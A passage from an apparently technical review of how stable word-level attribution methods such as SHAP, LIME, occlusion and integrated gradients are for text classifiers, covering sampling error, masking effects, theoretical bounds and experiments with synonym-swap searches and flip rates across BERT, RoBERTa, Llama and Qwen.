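Covert and Lee reduced the error further by pairing each sampled subset with its complement, the words it leaves out. Across four datasets, all tables rather than text, the original method needed between 2.5 and 14 times as many samples as the paired version. LIME's scores also contain sampling error, and Covert and Lee think some of their findings may apply to LIME.

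Sampling error is a serious problem for text. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, found that the top-ranked words often had little overlap between runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices), especially for longer texts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) illustrates the same problem with heatmaps of two Kernel SHAP runs on one Yelp review, and explains that longer texts need more samples for a reliable estimate.

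Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict a text's Shapley values directly, using examples whose scores they had estimated from many model calls. It was up to 60 times faster than the usual methods, and it returns the same scores every time it is run on the same text. Those scores can still be wrong, and repeat runs can't reveal the error, so a tester has to check accuracy in another way, for example by comparing the model's scores on some of the variants with those from a very long Kernel SHAP run.

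### How often two close scores change places

Suppose the exact scores of two words differ by 0.02, and sampling gives each estimated score an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.03. The standard error of the difference is then $0.03\sqrt{2} \approx 0.042$. The probability that a run puts the two words in the right order is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.02}{0.042}\right) \approx 0.68$$

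where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree if one gets the order right and the other gets it wrong, which happens with probability $2p(1-p) \approx 0.43$. On a text that nobody has edited, the two words change places between runs about 43% of the time.

| Samples | Standard error of each score | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.03 | 43% |
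| Four times as many | 0.015 | 29% |
| Sixteen times as many | 0.0075 | 6% |

Assuming that the errors in the scores are independent makes the explainer look slightly more stable than it is. The scores must add up to a fixed total, so an error in one tends to come with opposite errors in the others, which makes the differences between words' scores a little noisier.

This matters most for the top-1 flip rate. In the variant of "Funny, warm, clever little film", the word "clever" scored only 0.01 more than "amusing". With a standard error of 0.03 on each score, two runs on that variant would disagree about which word ranks higher 48% of the time. A tester who found a flip rate of 45% across texts like this one would learn almost nothing about the effect of rewording, because chance alone could produce that many flips.

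### Why repeat runs come before variants

Let $a$ be the exact score of a word in the original, $b$ the exact score of the matching word in the variant, and $\sigma$ the standard error of both estimates, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. If the two runs use independent samples, the average squared difference that a tester observes is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat a - \hat b)^2\bigr] = (a-b)^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

The tester needs $(a-b)^2$, but the comparison gives only the sum $(a-b)^2 + 2\sigma^2$. Using more variants doesn't help, because each new comparison also includes $2\sigma^2$. Comparing two runs on the unchanged text gives $2\sigma^2$ alone, because $a$ and $b$ are then equal, and the tester can subtract it from the sum.

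Suppose the average squared difference in a word's score is 0.0034 between originals and variants, and 0.0018 between repeat runs. Rewording accounts for the remaining 0.0016, a typical change of 0.04 in the score. Without the repeat runs, the tester would have reported a typical change of 0.058. The subtraction assumes the error is about the same for originals and variants, so it is safer to repeat the runs on some of the variants too.

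A tester should measure the variation between repeat runs before looking at any variant, because it determines how many samples the test needs and which thresholds make sense. With a standard error of 0.03, an unchanged word's score differs by more than 0.083 between two runs about 5% of the time, or about one word on average in a 20-word text. A rule that counted any change above 0.08 as instability would therefore reject many unchanged texts.

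Covert and Lee propose to stop sampling when the largest standard error among the scores is less than a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If those two scores are 0.5 and −0.3, the gap is 0.8 and the standard error has to fall to 0.008. If 100 samples gave a standard error of 0.03, this would take about $100 \times (0.03/0.008)^2 \approx 1{,}400$ samples. Even then, two words whose scores are 0.02 apart would change places between runs about 7% of the time.

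Fixing the random seed makes two runs on the same text identical, but the sampling error is still there and the tester can no longer see it. A fixed seed can also help by making the explainer hide the same positions in the original and the variant. For a given set of sampled subsets, Kernel SHAP's scores are a weighted sum of the model's outputs (if the program adds no penalty to the fit), so the difference between two attributions is the same weighted sum of the differences in output. If the outputs on matching masked texts are close, most of the sampling error cancels. The tester should repeat the comparison with several seeds and check how much the difference varies. Hiding the same positions works for synonym swaps, where the words line up, but not for free paraphrases.

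A worst-case search, which picks the variant with the largest change in attribution, tends to pick one with a large sampling error. Suppose a program tries 50 variants, none of which changes a word's exact score, and estimates the score for each with a standard error of 0.03. The highest estimate will be about 0.07 above the exact score on average. The tester should therefore recompute the chosen variant's attribution with new samples.

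### Fillers and units

The choice of filler changes the quantity that Kernel SHAP estimates, so sampling more subsets can't remove its effect. According to Sarpong and Commey, Kernel SHAP by default takes its fillers from a fixed reference set, regardless of which words remain. If a program did this word by word, "a sometimes tedious film" without "tedious" might become "a sometimes the film".

If the program draws a new reference set at random for each run, the scores will vary even if it tests every subset of words. Using the same reference set throughout removes this variation, but the scores still depend on which texts are in the set. Using a single mask instead avoids the random choice, though the mask may affect the model's output in ways unrelated to the missing word.

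The units matter because an edit can change how many there are. Earlier, "truly" lost part of its score when the model split "exasperating" in two. Extra units also increase the sampling error. Two more units quadruple the number of subsets, so the same number of model calls covers a much smaller share of them. Larger units are not necessarily more stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME was especially sensitive to small changes in images, and attributed this to its units, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. A small change that moves the boundary of a patch can give many pixels a new score at once.

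### Masked texts the model has never seen

SHAP gives a lot of weight to texts with many missing words. When words are added in random order, each word is equally likely to take any position, so about half of its score comes from texts in which at least half of the other words are missing. Such texts are rare in classifiers' training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this is a problem. They accept that if a model's confidence drops when we mask a word, the masking caused the drop, so an attribution based on such drops can accurately describe how this model reacts to masks. But people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it learned nothing about masks from that data. Its output on a heavily masked text depends partly on accidents,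 such as the random numbers used to start its training.

One example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves an input of one mask. Every attribution for this model depends on its output for that input, which never appeared in training.

In the "not good" example, the invented classifier gave a probability of 0.5 for "positive" when both words were masked. Suppose that another training run produced a classifier that gave 0.7 in that case but the same outputs as before for "not", "good" and "not good". The score of "not" would fall from −0.45 to −0.55, and the score of "good" from +0.05 to −0.05. "Good" would then appear to count against "positive", although the two classifiers agree on every text that contains a real word.

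In general, changing the output on the empty text by $c$ changes every word's score by $-c/n$, where $n$ is the number of words. This doesn't change the ranking and has little effect in a long text, but it can reverse the signs of small scores. Erratic outputs on partly masked texts can also change the ranking.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much different fillers reduce a model's accuracy. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on each of two datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared five ways of removing the same words. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the reduced texts more closely resembled the model's training data.

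Replacing words with a mask and blocking the model's attention to them worked best. Replacing a word's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 percentage points worse than a mask for BERT on SST-2, and deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa on the same data. Averaging over plausible replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, since these replacements should give the most natural texts. The plausible words may add evidence of their own, as when "superb" replaces "tedious". If so, accuracy is a poor measure of how familiar those texts were.

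They also tried to solve the problem by training the model on masked texts. Each training batch contained a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words. For BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between fillers. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

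The training also changed how the models responded to fragments of the text. On SNLI, a search for the best small set of words to keep found sets that made an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. After the extra training, the best sets left the model about 14 points less confident than the full text did. The ordinary model's confidence in the fragments was probably an artefact of how unusual they were as inputs.

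A developer can use this remedy before running a stability test, but someone testing another company's model can't. The remedy also produces a different model, whose attributions may not describe the original. Hase and colleagues don't claim it completely removes the influence of the random starting point.

Repeat runs of SHAP or LIME on the same text can't reveal variation that comes from how the model responds to masked text, because a fixed model gives the same output every time it sees the same masked text. But two texts that differ by one synonym produce different masked texts, and the model may respond to them in unrelated ways. Low variation across repeat runs therefore shows only that the explainer has precisely estimated the quantity it is designed to estimate.

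### The 2018 measurements

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by dividing the change in the attribution by the change in the input. This ratio is known as a *local Lipschitz estimate*. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The estimate is "local" because it covers only inputs within a set distance of the original, for which they use 0.1.

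They had no formula for the largest ratio, so they searched for it with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next input to try. The search was limited to 200 attributions for most explainers and 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A longer search might have found larger ratios for these two, so the comparison may have favoured them.

For inputs that can't change gradually, they used a version that compares only examples in an existing collection $X$:

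$$\tilde{L}_X(x_i) = \max_{\substack{x_j \in X,\; x_j \neq x_i \\ \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert \le \epsilon}} \frac{\lVert e(x_i) - e(x_j)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert_2}$$

This version is more natural for text, although a collection of reviews may contain few pairs close enough to compare. They used it on about 600 records of criminal defendants, and most of the features in those records are categories.

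Their clearest demonstration used artificial data with two features. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but for a neural network with two layers, the explanations varied considerably between neighbouring inputs and often disagreed with each other. The difference is easy to understand for SHAP. If a model's output is $b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ and a missing feature takes a fixed value $r_i$, the SHAP score is

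$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

In a linear model, moving $x_i$ by 0.1 changes the score by $0.1\,w_i$, wherever the input lies. A neural network has no constant weight for each feature, so a feature's effect can be large at one input and small at the next. With two features there are only four subsets to evaluate, so sampling subsets can't explain why the SHAP values varied. The features' effects on the network's output probably did differ between neighbouring inputs.

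Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found instability when they added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The predicted probabilities barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, and dramatically for LIME and occlusion. Because the noise was random, this result doesn't depend on a worst-case search. For a photograph of a dog, they searched for and found an almost identical image with a predicted probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, yet a gradient method gave a very different explanation. Overall, they concluded that methods like LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and measure how the output changes, were less stable than gradient methods.

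These results date from 2018 and don't cover text. The ratio also has two weaknesses as a measure of the explainer. One is that it magnifies chance. If each of ten scores has a standard error of 0.03, two attributions of the same input are typically about 0.13 apart. Dividing that by an input distance of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.3, and dividing by 0.01 gives 13. A search for the largest ratio can therefore find a high value just because an input is very close to the original and its attribution has a large random error. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no repeat runs on unchanged inputs, so we can't tell how much of LIME's poor result was due to chance.

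The other weakness is that an accurate explainer also gets a large ratio when the model's behavior changes abruptly, as in the decision tree example. One set of experiments used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so some of the largest ratios may have accurately reflected abrupt changes in the model.

### How far exact scores can move

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, calculated how far an attribution can move if there is no sampling error. Their results cover explainers that remove features and combine the model's outputs, including SHAP and occlusion. They assume that the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, measured as a straight-line distance. If missing features take fixed values, or values drawn without regard to the features still present, then for an input with $n$ features

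$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{n}\; L\; \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

This is closely related to the earlier result that each exact SHAP score changes by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the outputs on matching masked texts differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Under the assumption about $L$, $\varepsilon$ is at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. If all $n$ scores change by $2\varepsilon$, the Euclidean norm of the change is $2\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

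One of their artificial models was a logistic regression on four features with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1. Its steepest slope is $L = \sqrt{35}/4 \approx 1.48$, so the attribution can change by at most about 5.9 times the change in the input. Moving the input by 0.1, for example, changes it by no more than about 0.59.

The limit is higher if the filler depends on the features that are still present, as when a language model guesses a missing word from its context. Lin and colleagues then also have to assume that the output never exceeds some size $B$, which is 1 for a probability, and that the distribution of fillers doesn't change too quickly as the visible features change. If $M$ is the maximum rate at which that distribution can change, $L + 2BM$ replaces $L$ in the formula. For example, replacing "film" with "meal" could change the likely fillers for the rest of the sentence, which alone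 could change the scores.

The formula applies to text if $x$ is the list of word vectors and each word counts as one feature. But a tester can't make an edit as small as they like, because the vectors for two words, such as "film" and "flick", are a fixed distance apart. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the formula is useful only if $L$ times that distance is less than 1. With $L = 5$ and a distance of 0.5, the limit on the change in probability would be 2.5. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ takes a lot of computation to calculate for realistic networks and that their limits are often far too conservative, because $L$ comes from the steepest slope anywhere.

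For a single word swap, we can derive a tighter limit without $L$. Suppose the variant replaces only word $j$, every other word keeps its place, and the filler doesn't depend on the hidden word. Whenever word $j$ is missing, the original and the variant are then the same text and have the same output. The score of word $j$ is an average of changes from a text without it to a text with it, and only the second output can differ, by at most $\varepsilon$. Any other word $i$ arrives after word $j$ in half of all orders. Its contribution can change only in those orders, by at most $2\varepsilon$, which averages out to at most $\varepsilon$. For every word, therefore,

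$$|\phi_i - \phi'_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Replacing "good" with "great" after "not" changed the model's output by at most 0.1 and the SHAP scores by 0.025 and 0.075. If a single swap changes an exact SHAP score by 0.3, the model's outputs for the two texts must differ by at least 0.3 under at least one masking.

Occlusion doesn't have this advantage, because nearly every text it tests contains the swapped word, so the scores of the other words can change by $2\varepsilon$. A second limit from Lin and colleagues, based on the combined size of the output changes over all subsets, also favors SHAP. It multiplies that size by $\sqrt{2/n}$ for SHAP and by $\sqrt{n+1}$ for occlusion, or 0.32 and 4.6 for 20 words. If the model's output jumps on only a few masked texts, SHAP averages most of the jump away, while occlusion may base a word's whole score on it.

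They conclude that an attribution's stability in some sense reduces to the model's stability, because a reasonable explainer can't make the other factors in the limit much smaller. They tested this by training networks with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters and so tends to lower $L$. Stronger weight decay made SHAP scores more stable on wine data and several image datasets, though the strongest settings also reduced accuracy on one image dataset.

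This kind of theory mostly concerns edits that leave the prediction unchanged. In *EnsembleSHAP*, Wang and Jia (2026) address the opposite case, where an attacker changes a few words to alter the prediction while keeping the explanation the same. They study models that mask many random subsets of a text and take a majority vote over the predictions. They score each word by how often the subsets that contain it vote for the predicted label, and they aim to guarantee that the highest-scoring words will include the words the attacker changed. A stability test that rewards unchanged attributions would miss this kind of attack.

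### Changes to the model

Attributions can also change when the model changes, for example when a company compresses it to save memory. The same limit of $2\varepsilon$ per score applies if the outputs of the old and new models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input, including masked texts. Two models can agree on every real text and still have very different attributions, as the two classifiers for "not good" did.

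Lin and colleagues show this with two features that are always equal in the data. One model uses only the first feature and the other uses only the second, so their predictions are identical. Replacing one feature with a fixed value makes the two features unequal, and the models' attributions then differ widely. The attributions are nearly the same if the replacement value depends on the other feature. A replacement value that depends on context can therefore make attributions more stable when the model changes, even though it can make them less stable when the input changes. Because masked inputs can differ from real ones, it is also possible to build models for which SHAP gives misleading explanations.

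Retraining a model on slightly different data can change the attributions even more. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained a model to distinguish two types of leukaemia from the activity of 7,129 genes in 72 patients. The model scored perfectly with each of three different splits of the patients into training and test sets, but the top three genes by SHAP score differed substantially between splits.

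They propose to draw many random samples of the data, train a new model on each, and look at the whole distribution of a feature's SHAP scores. For each model, they add up the absolute scores of a feature over the examples left out of its training. If $P_0$ is the share of models for which this total is zero, $m$ the median of the other totals, and $s$ the standard deviation of all of them, the feature's RoSHAP value is

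$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

A feature that is never zero, with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, gets a value of 50. A feature with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 12 gets only 12, although its median is higher.

In one simulation, only ten of 1,000 features carried information about the label. A single SHAP analysis ranked four of those ten in its top ten and gave the most informative feature a score of zero. Ranking by RoSHAP over 1,000 trained models put seven of the informative features in the top ten. With only 600 examples in the data, a single model could easily overlook a useful feature.

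This spread differs from repeat-run variation because each new model may really rely on different features. A tester who subtracted it from the effect of rewording would hide real instability in the model that people use. The spread matters for broader claims, such as that classifiers trained on these reviews rely on the word "tedious". A company making that claim would need to train several classifiers and compare them. If it claims only that its current classifier relies on "tedious", repeat runs on that classifier give the right margin of error. Xiang and colleagues worked with tables and images, so their results don't establish how large this spread is for text classifiers.

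## What experiments on text models have found

Some experiments use ordinary edits, such as random synonym swaps, and others use a worst-case search. Their figures can't be compared, because a search tries many variants of each text. Suppose that, for a given model and explainer, 5% of harmless variants change the explanation's top word. A test with one random variant per text would give a flip rate of about 5%, while a search that tried 50 independent variants of each text would find at least one flip in $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ of the texts.

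The worst-case figure matters when someone could gain from influencing the explanation, such as an organisation that chooses how to word the records it gives a model. The ordinary figure better indicates what most users will see.

### A search for the least similar ranking

Yin and colleagues tested eight explainers on BERT, a language model from 2018 that they had trained to classify texts. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets and searched for a bad variant of each text as follows:

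1. Compute the attribution of the original and rank its words.
2. Collect synonyms for each word from its neighbours in embedding space, leaving out antonyms.
3. Start with the top-ranked word. Try each of its synonyms, recompute the attribution every time, and keep the synonym that changes the ranking most.
4. Do the same for the next word in the ranking.
5. Stop after four swaps, or when the probability of the predicted label has changed by more than 0.1.
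6. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the first ranking and the last.

The search is greedy, meaning that at each step it makes the swap that lowers the score most and never goes back. It can therefore miss a combination of swaps that lowers the score further, so the true worst-case score may be lower than reported. Four swaps is also a lot for SST-2, where sentences average 19 words.

The table gives the average correlations, which Yin and colleagues call stability. The last column gives comprehensiveness, a measure of how far the model's output falls when the tester removes the top-ranked words. A higher value means the explainer found words the model relied on.

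| Explainer | Stability, SST-2 | Stability, Yelp | Stability, AG News | Comprehensiveness, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 | 0.371 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 | 0.420 |
| Occlusion | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 | 0.498 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.562 |
| Gradient × input | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.257 |
| Random scores | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 | 0.202 |

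The row for random scores shows how much the search itself lowers the correlation. Two random rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the search picks the least similar of many, which lowers the average to −0.343. The search will also lower the correlation for an explainer with a lot of random error, so LIME's 0.002 on Yelp is still well above what chance would give.

The two gradient rows come from the same gradients. Scores in the first row are the lengths of each word's gradient vector, which are never negative. Scores in the second are the gradient multiplied by the word's own vector, which can be positive or negative. This choice alone changes the stability on SST-2 from 0.850 to 0.336. Part of the 0.850 may come from discarding the signs, as with Zaman and Belinkov's translations.

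On SST-2, LIME is far less stable than the gradient's length but has the highest comprehensiveness of all the explainers. A tester who used only one of these measures would therefore choose a different explainer depending on which measure it was. Neither measure is neutral. For example, comprehensiveness probably favours LIME and occlusion because all three work by removing words. Yin and colleagues conclude that people should choose an explainer based on the notion of faithfulness that suits their purpose.

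They also propose an explainer, which moves the word vectors in several small steps that lower the model's confidence and scores each word by how far its vector has moved. It had the highest stability on all three datasets (0.853, 0.832 and 0.869), although on SST-2 it beat the plain gradient by only 0.003.

A reader would reject some of the published variants. In one news report, the search replaced "billion" with "trillion" and "general motors" with "comprehensive motors". The model's output did not change, and the correlation for an explainer called DeepLIFT fell to 0.317. In a Yelp review, "always willing to help" became "always loan to help". Two of the BERT examples also changed the output by 0.12 and 0.15, above the limit of 0.1, perhaps because the search stops only after a swap has exceeded that limit.

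### How much a search adds to random swaps

Sinha and colleagues compared the variants from their search with variants picked at random from the same candidates, which separates the effect of searching from the effect of swapping words. The table gives the average Spearman correlation for integrated gradients on SST-2, with the search set to find the largest distance between the two lists of scores.

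| Model | Up to 10% of words swapped: search | Up to 10%: random | 40–50% swapped: search | 40–50%: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| BERT, trained against attacks | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

When up to 10% of the words are swapped, the random variants have an average correlation of 0.78 across the three models, compared with 0.61 for the variants found by the search. Random swaps alone therefore account for more than half of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1. When 40% to 50% of the words are swapped, they account for about four-fifths of it.

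Random error in the explainer can't be the cause, because integrated gradients involves no sampling. Poor synonyms could explain much of it. On SST-2, the original sentences had an average perplexity of 131, while all candidates averaged between 273 and 389, depending on the model. The variants that the search chose were more fluent, at 238 to 287. The random variants therefore only roughly represent ordinary edits, and probably make harmless rewording look worse than it is.

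Falling confidence could also justify a change in the attribution, as it did in DistilBERT's "tedious film" example. On SST-2, DistilBERT's average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four swaps. RoBERTa's stayed at 0.98, but its attributions also changed more with each additional swap. A limit on the change in output would therefore have removed few of RoBERTa's variants, though the model may have reached the same output in a different way.

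The third model had gone through adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. Ju and colleagues recommended testing explainers on models of this kind, in the hope that such models treat similar texts alike. In this experiment, the third model had the lowest correlation in every column. Sinha and colleagues did not test an ordinary BERT for comparison, so we can't tell whether the training raised or lowered the correlation.

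At about the same time, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a broader search over five datasets and six types of model. Their program, TextExplanationFooler, masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how much they affect the attribution. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 15 synonyms for each and picks the one that changes the attribution most while keeping the predicted label. It stops at a set share of the words, at most 40%.

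In one example, a review praises a horror film for its "friday-night excitement and milla power". The program replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The model's confidence stayed at 0.99, but the Pearson correlation between the integrated-gradients attributions for the two versions fell below 0.2. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks.

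The search lowered the correlation more than random swaps did for every combination of dataset, model and explainer. Ivankay and colleagues also randomized the choice of words to replace and the choice of synonyms, one at a time. Randomizing the synonyms weakened the search more, so a tester looking for bad cases should focus on trying more synonyms.

None of the six types of model had clearly more stable explanations than the others when the explainer was integrated gradients or the plain gradient. The types ranged from older networks to BERT and RoBERTa, but none was a large language model.

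They also tested an attack that needs no access to the model, in which they applied a fixed list of the swaps their program had made most often to new texts. This still lowered the correlation, but the list for film reviews replaces "movie" with "cinematographic" and "bad" with "wicked", so "a bad movie" would become "a wicked cinematographic". A changed explanation is hardly a fault in the explainer when the text has changed this much. The sentence similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases, but this is little evidence that the edits preserved meaning, since even TextFooler's stricter threshold had let an edit remove a negation.

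### How much of the change is LIME's own randomness

Burger and colleagues measured how much LIME's attributions vary when the text is unchanged. They varied the number of samples between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each attribution with the one from the default of 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of symptoms and 82% for short texts that the models classified for gender bias, but only 71.5% for film reviews, which are much longer. Below about 4,000 samples, even a small change in the number of samples greatly changed the attribution for a film review.

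Sinha and colleagues used 500 samples, which Burger and colleagues argue is few enough to greatly overstate LIME's instability. Yin and colleagues chose among 100, 200, 500 and 800 samples, even though their Yelp reviews average 120 words. Much of LIME's low stability on Yelp may therefore be sampling error that the search picked out.

Burger and colleagues then ran their own search, XAIFooler, with 1,500 to 4,500 samples, depending on text length. It could replace up to 10% of the words, or three words in a short text, and it did not change the top-scoring words. The table gives the share of top words that stayed at the top, averaged over DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa.

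| Texts | Top words counted | LIME run again, no edits | Random swaps | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Gender-bias texts | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On film reviews, the search displaced 27% of the top words, but rerunning LIME on the unedited reviews displaced 17%, so the edits don't account for the whole 27%. On the two longer kinds of text, random swaps had almost no effect beyond that of LIME's own randomness.

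On the gender-bias texts, random word swaps changed the explanations nearly as much as swaps chosen by the search. These texts average only 11 words, so three swaps replace more than a quarter of a typical text. The random swaps also preserved less of the meaning, with an average sentence similarity of about 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the search.

### Ordinary edits to models that select their own evidence

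In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) used models that need no separate explainer. As in the model that Ju and colleagues built, one part selects some words and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. The selection does not have to be estimated, so a change in it is a real change in what the second part receives.

They trained two such models to rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale. One model makes a yes-or-no choice for each word. The other gives each word a weight from 0 to 1, and any word with a weight above zero counted as selected. Each model selected about a quarter of the words.

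Each variant replaced a single noun, verb or adjective. The program took BERT's top 30 predictions for the hidden word and kept only those that WordNet listed as synonyms. The changes were small, such as "slice" for "piece" or "usage" for "use". People judged that 91 of 100 variants had the same sentiment as the original, and that the evidence selected for the original was still adequate for all 91.

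Among the variants that kept the predicted label, the selection changed in 33.5% of cases for the model with weights and 22.6% for the other. Even if every faulty edit had changed the selection, that would explain only about nine percentage points. The rest looks like real instability in the models under the mildest kind of rewording.

About three-quarters of the changes in the model with weights, and 95% in the yes-or-no model, involved only one word. In the yes-or-no model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word itself, which the model started or stopped selecting. In the model with weights, only 29.6% were, and a swap often affected a word at least five words away. Some of these distant changes may be slight, since a weight that rises from 0 to 0.01 counts as a new selection.

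Ju and colleagues found larger changes in a similar model by searching for edits. By editing 10% of the words, they could replace the whole selection for almost a third of the sentences, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that most single edits left the selection unchanged. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ.

The more accurate of Zheng and colleagues' two models was also the less stable, though neither was very accurate (47.3% and 43.3% with five labels), and a more accurate model might be more stable. Graduate students who knew machine learning couldn't predict the changes. After seeing ten examples, they correctly matched selections to the original and edited sentences in 45 of 80 cases, close to chance.

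### Flip rates for larger models

Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of ordinary edits described here so far. They compared *encoders* with *decoders*. Encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, turn a text into vectors, and a final layer turns these into a label. Decoders, such as Llama and Qwen, are language models that generate text one piece at a time. The researchers prompted the decoders to name a label and recorded the probability of each possible answer.

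The experiment used 200 texts from each of three datasets and 18 edits of each text, which gives 64,800 cases over the six models. The explainer was occlusion, and the main measure was the top-1 flip rate, the share of cases in which the top-ranked word changed.

| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Cases with the same predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 100.0% |
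| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 98.5% |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders, which date from 2024. Leaving out the cases where the predicted label changed made little difference. The rate stayed at about 0.47 for the encoders and fell to between 0.075 and 0.133 for the decoders. The top five words also overlapped less for the encoders (0.60 to 0.62) than for the decoders (0.85 to 0.89).

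These averages mix edits that preserve meaning with edits that often destroy it.

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give separate flip rates for typing errors, but if the six kinds of edit count equally, the encoders' average flip rate of 0.470 implies a rate of about 0.62 for typing errors. On that assumption, deletion and shuffling contribute more than half of the 0.470, and synonyms and back-translation together contribute only about 0.01.

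The reported difference between the two groups is therefore less than one case in a hundred for the kind of edit a stability test is meant to use. The headline result, that decoders have flip rates 73% lower, comes mostly from damaged text. It is still useful to a company whose customers make typing errors, but it is little evidence about how the models handle harmless rewording.

### Did the edits change the text?

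The low rates for synonyms and back-translation are hard to believe. The program replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the words with synonyms. If it compared the top words themselves, every replacement of the top word counted as a flip. Random replacement would change the top word in about 12% of longer texts, averaged over the three settings, which is four times the reported flip rate.

The printed formula compares positions instead, so a synonym in the same place would not count as a flip. But under that formula, the top word would have to stay in exactly the same position after back-translation about 97% of the time. That seems unlikely, because the texts include film reviews averaging more than 200 words, and a translation that adds or drops one early word shifts the position of every word after it.

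On either reading, some of the variants must have been identical to their originals, and many probably were. The program rounds down the number of words to change, so at the 5% setting it changes nothing in a text of fewer than 20 words, and sentences in SST-2 average about 19. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many variants differed from the original. If only one in twenty did, an overall flip rate of 0.03 would mean a rate of 0.60 among the variants that differed.

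A tester can avoid this problem by counting the unaltered variants and leaving them out. They belong with the repeat runs because they measure only how the explainer behaves on the same text.

### Is the gap due to the type of model?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of model type from the effect of model size. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. A fair comparison would need smaller decoders or larger encoders.

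Their own figures suggest that size could explain the gap even if the type of model made no difference. From 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, Llama's flip rate fell from 0.150 to 0.083. If the rate followed the same proportional trend down to 110 million parameters, it would be about 0.48, almost exactly BERT's rate. However, two models are a very weak basis for a trend, and this calculation extends it far beyond the data.

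The encoders' predictions raise a more serious doubt. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases, to one decimal place, on each of the three datasets. Those cases include reviews with a fifth of the words deleted, and a working classifier should sometimes change its label when "not" or "hardly" is deleted. The decoders changed their label in 1.5% to 3.9% of cases.

One possible explanation is that the encoders had not learned the task. BERT and RoBERTa come without a final layer for classifying sentiment or news topics, so a developer has to add one and train it on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. With an untrained final layer, a model may give nearly the same output for every text. Its label would then stay the same after any edit, and the tiny differences that occlusion measures would be close to noise, so the top word would change easily.

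Zhang and colleagues do not report how they fine-tuned the encoders or how accurate the encoders were. They write that encoders met the accuracy thresholds in their own work on personnel and compliance records, but they give no figures for that either. If the encoders were properly trained, their combination of stable labels and unstable attributions, which Zhang and colleagues call the "Inconsistency Paradox", would be an important finding. An accuracy figure for each model would largely settle whether the encoders were properly trained.

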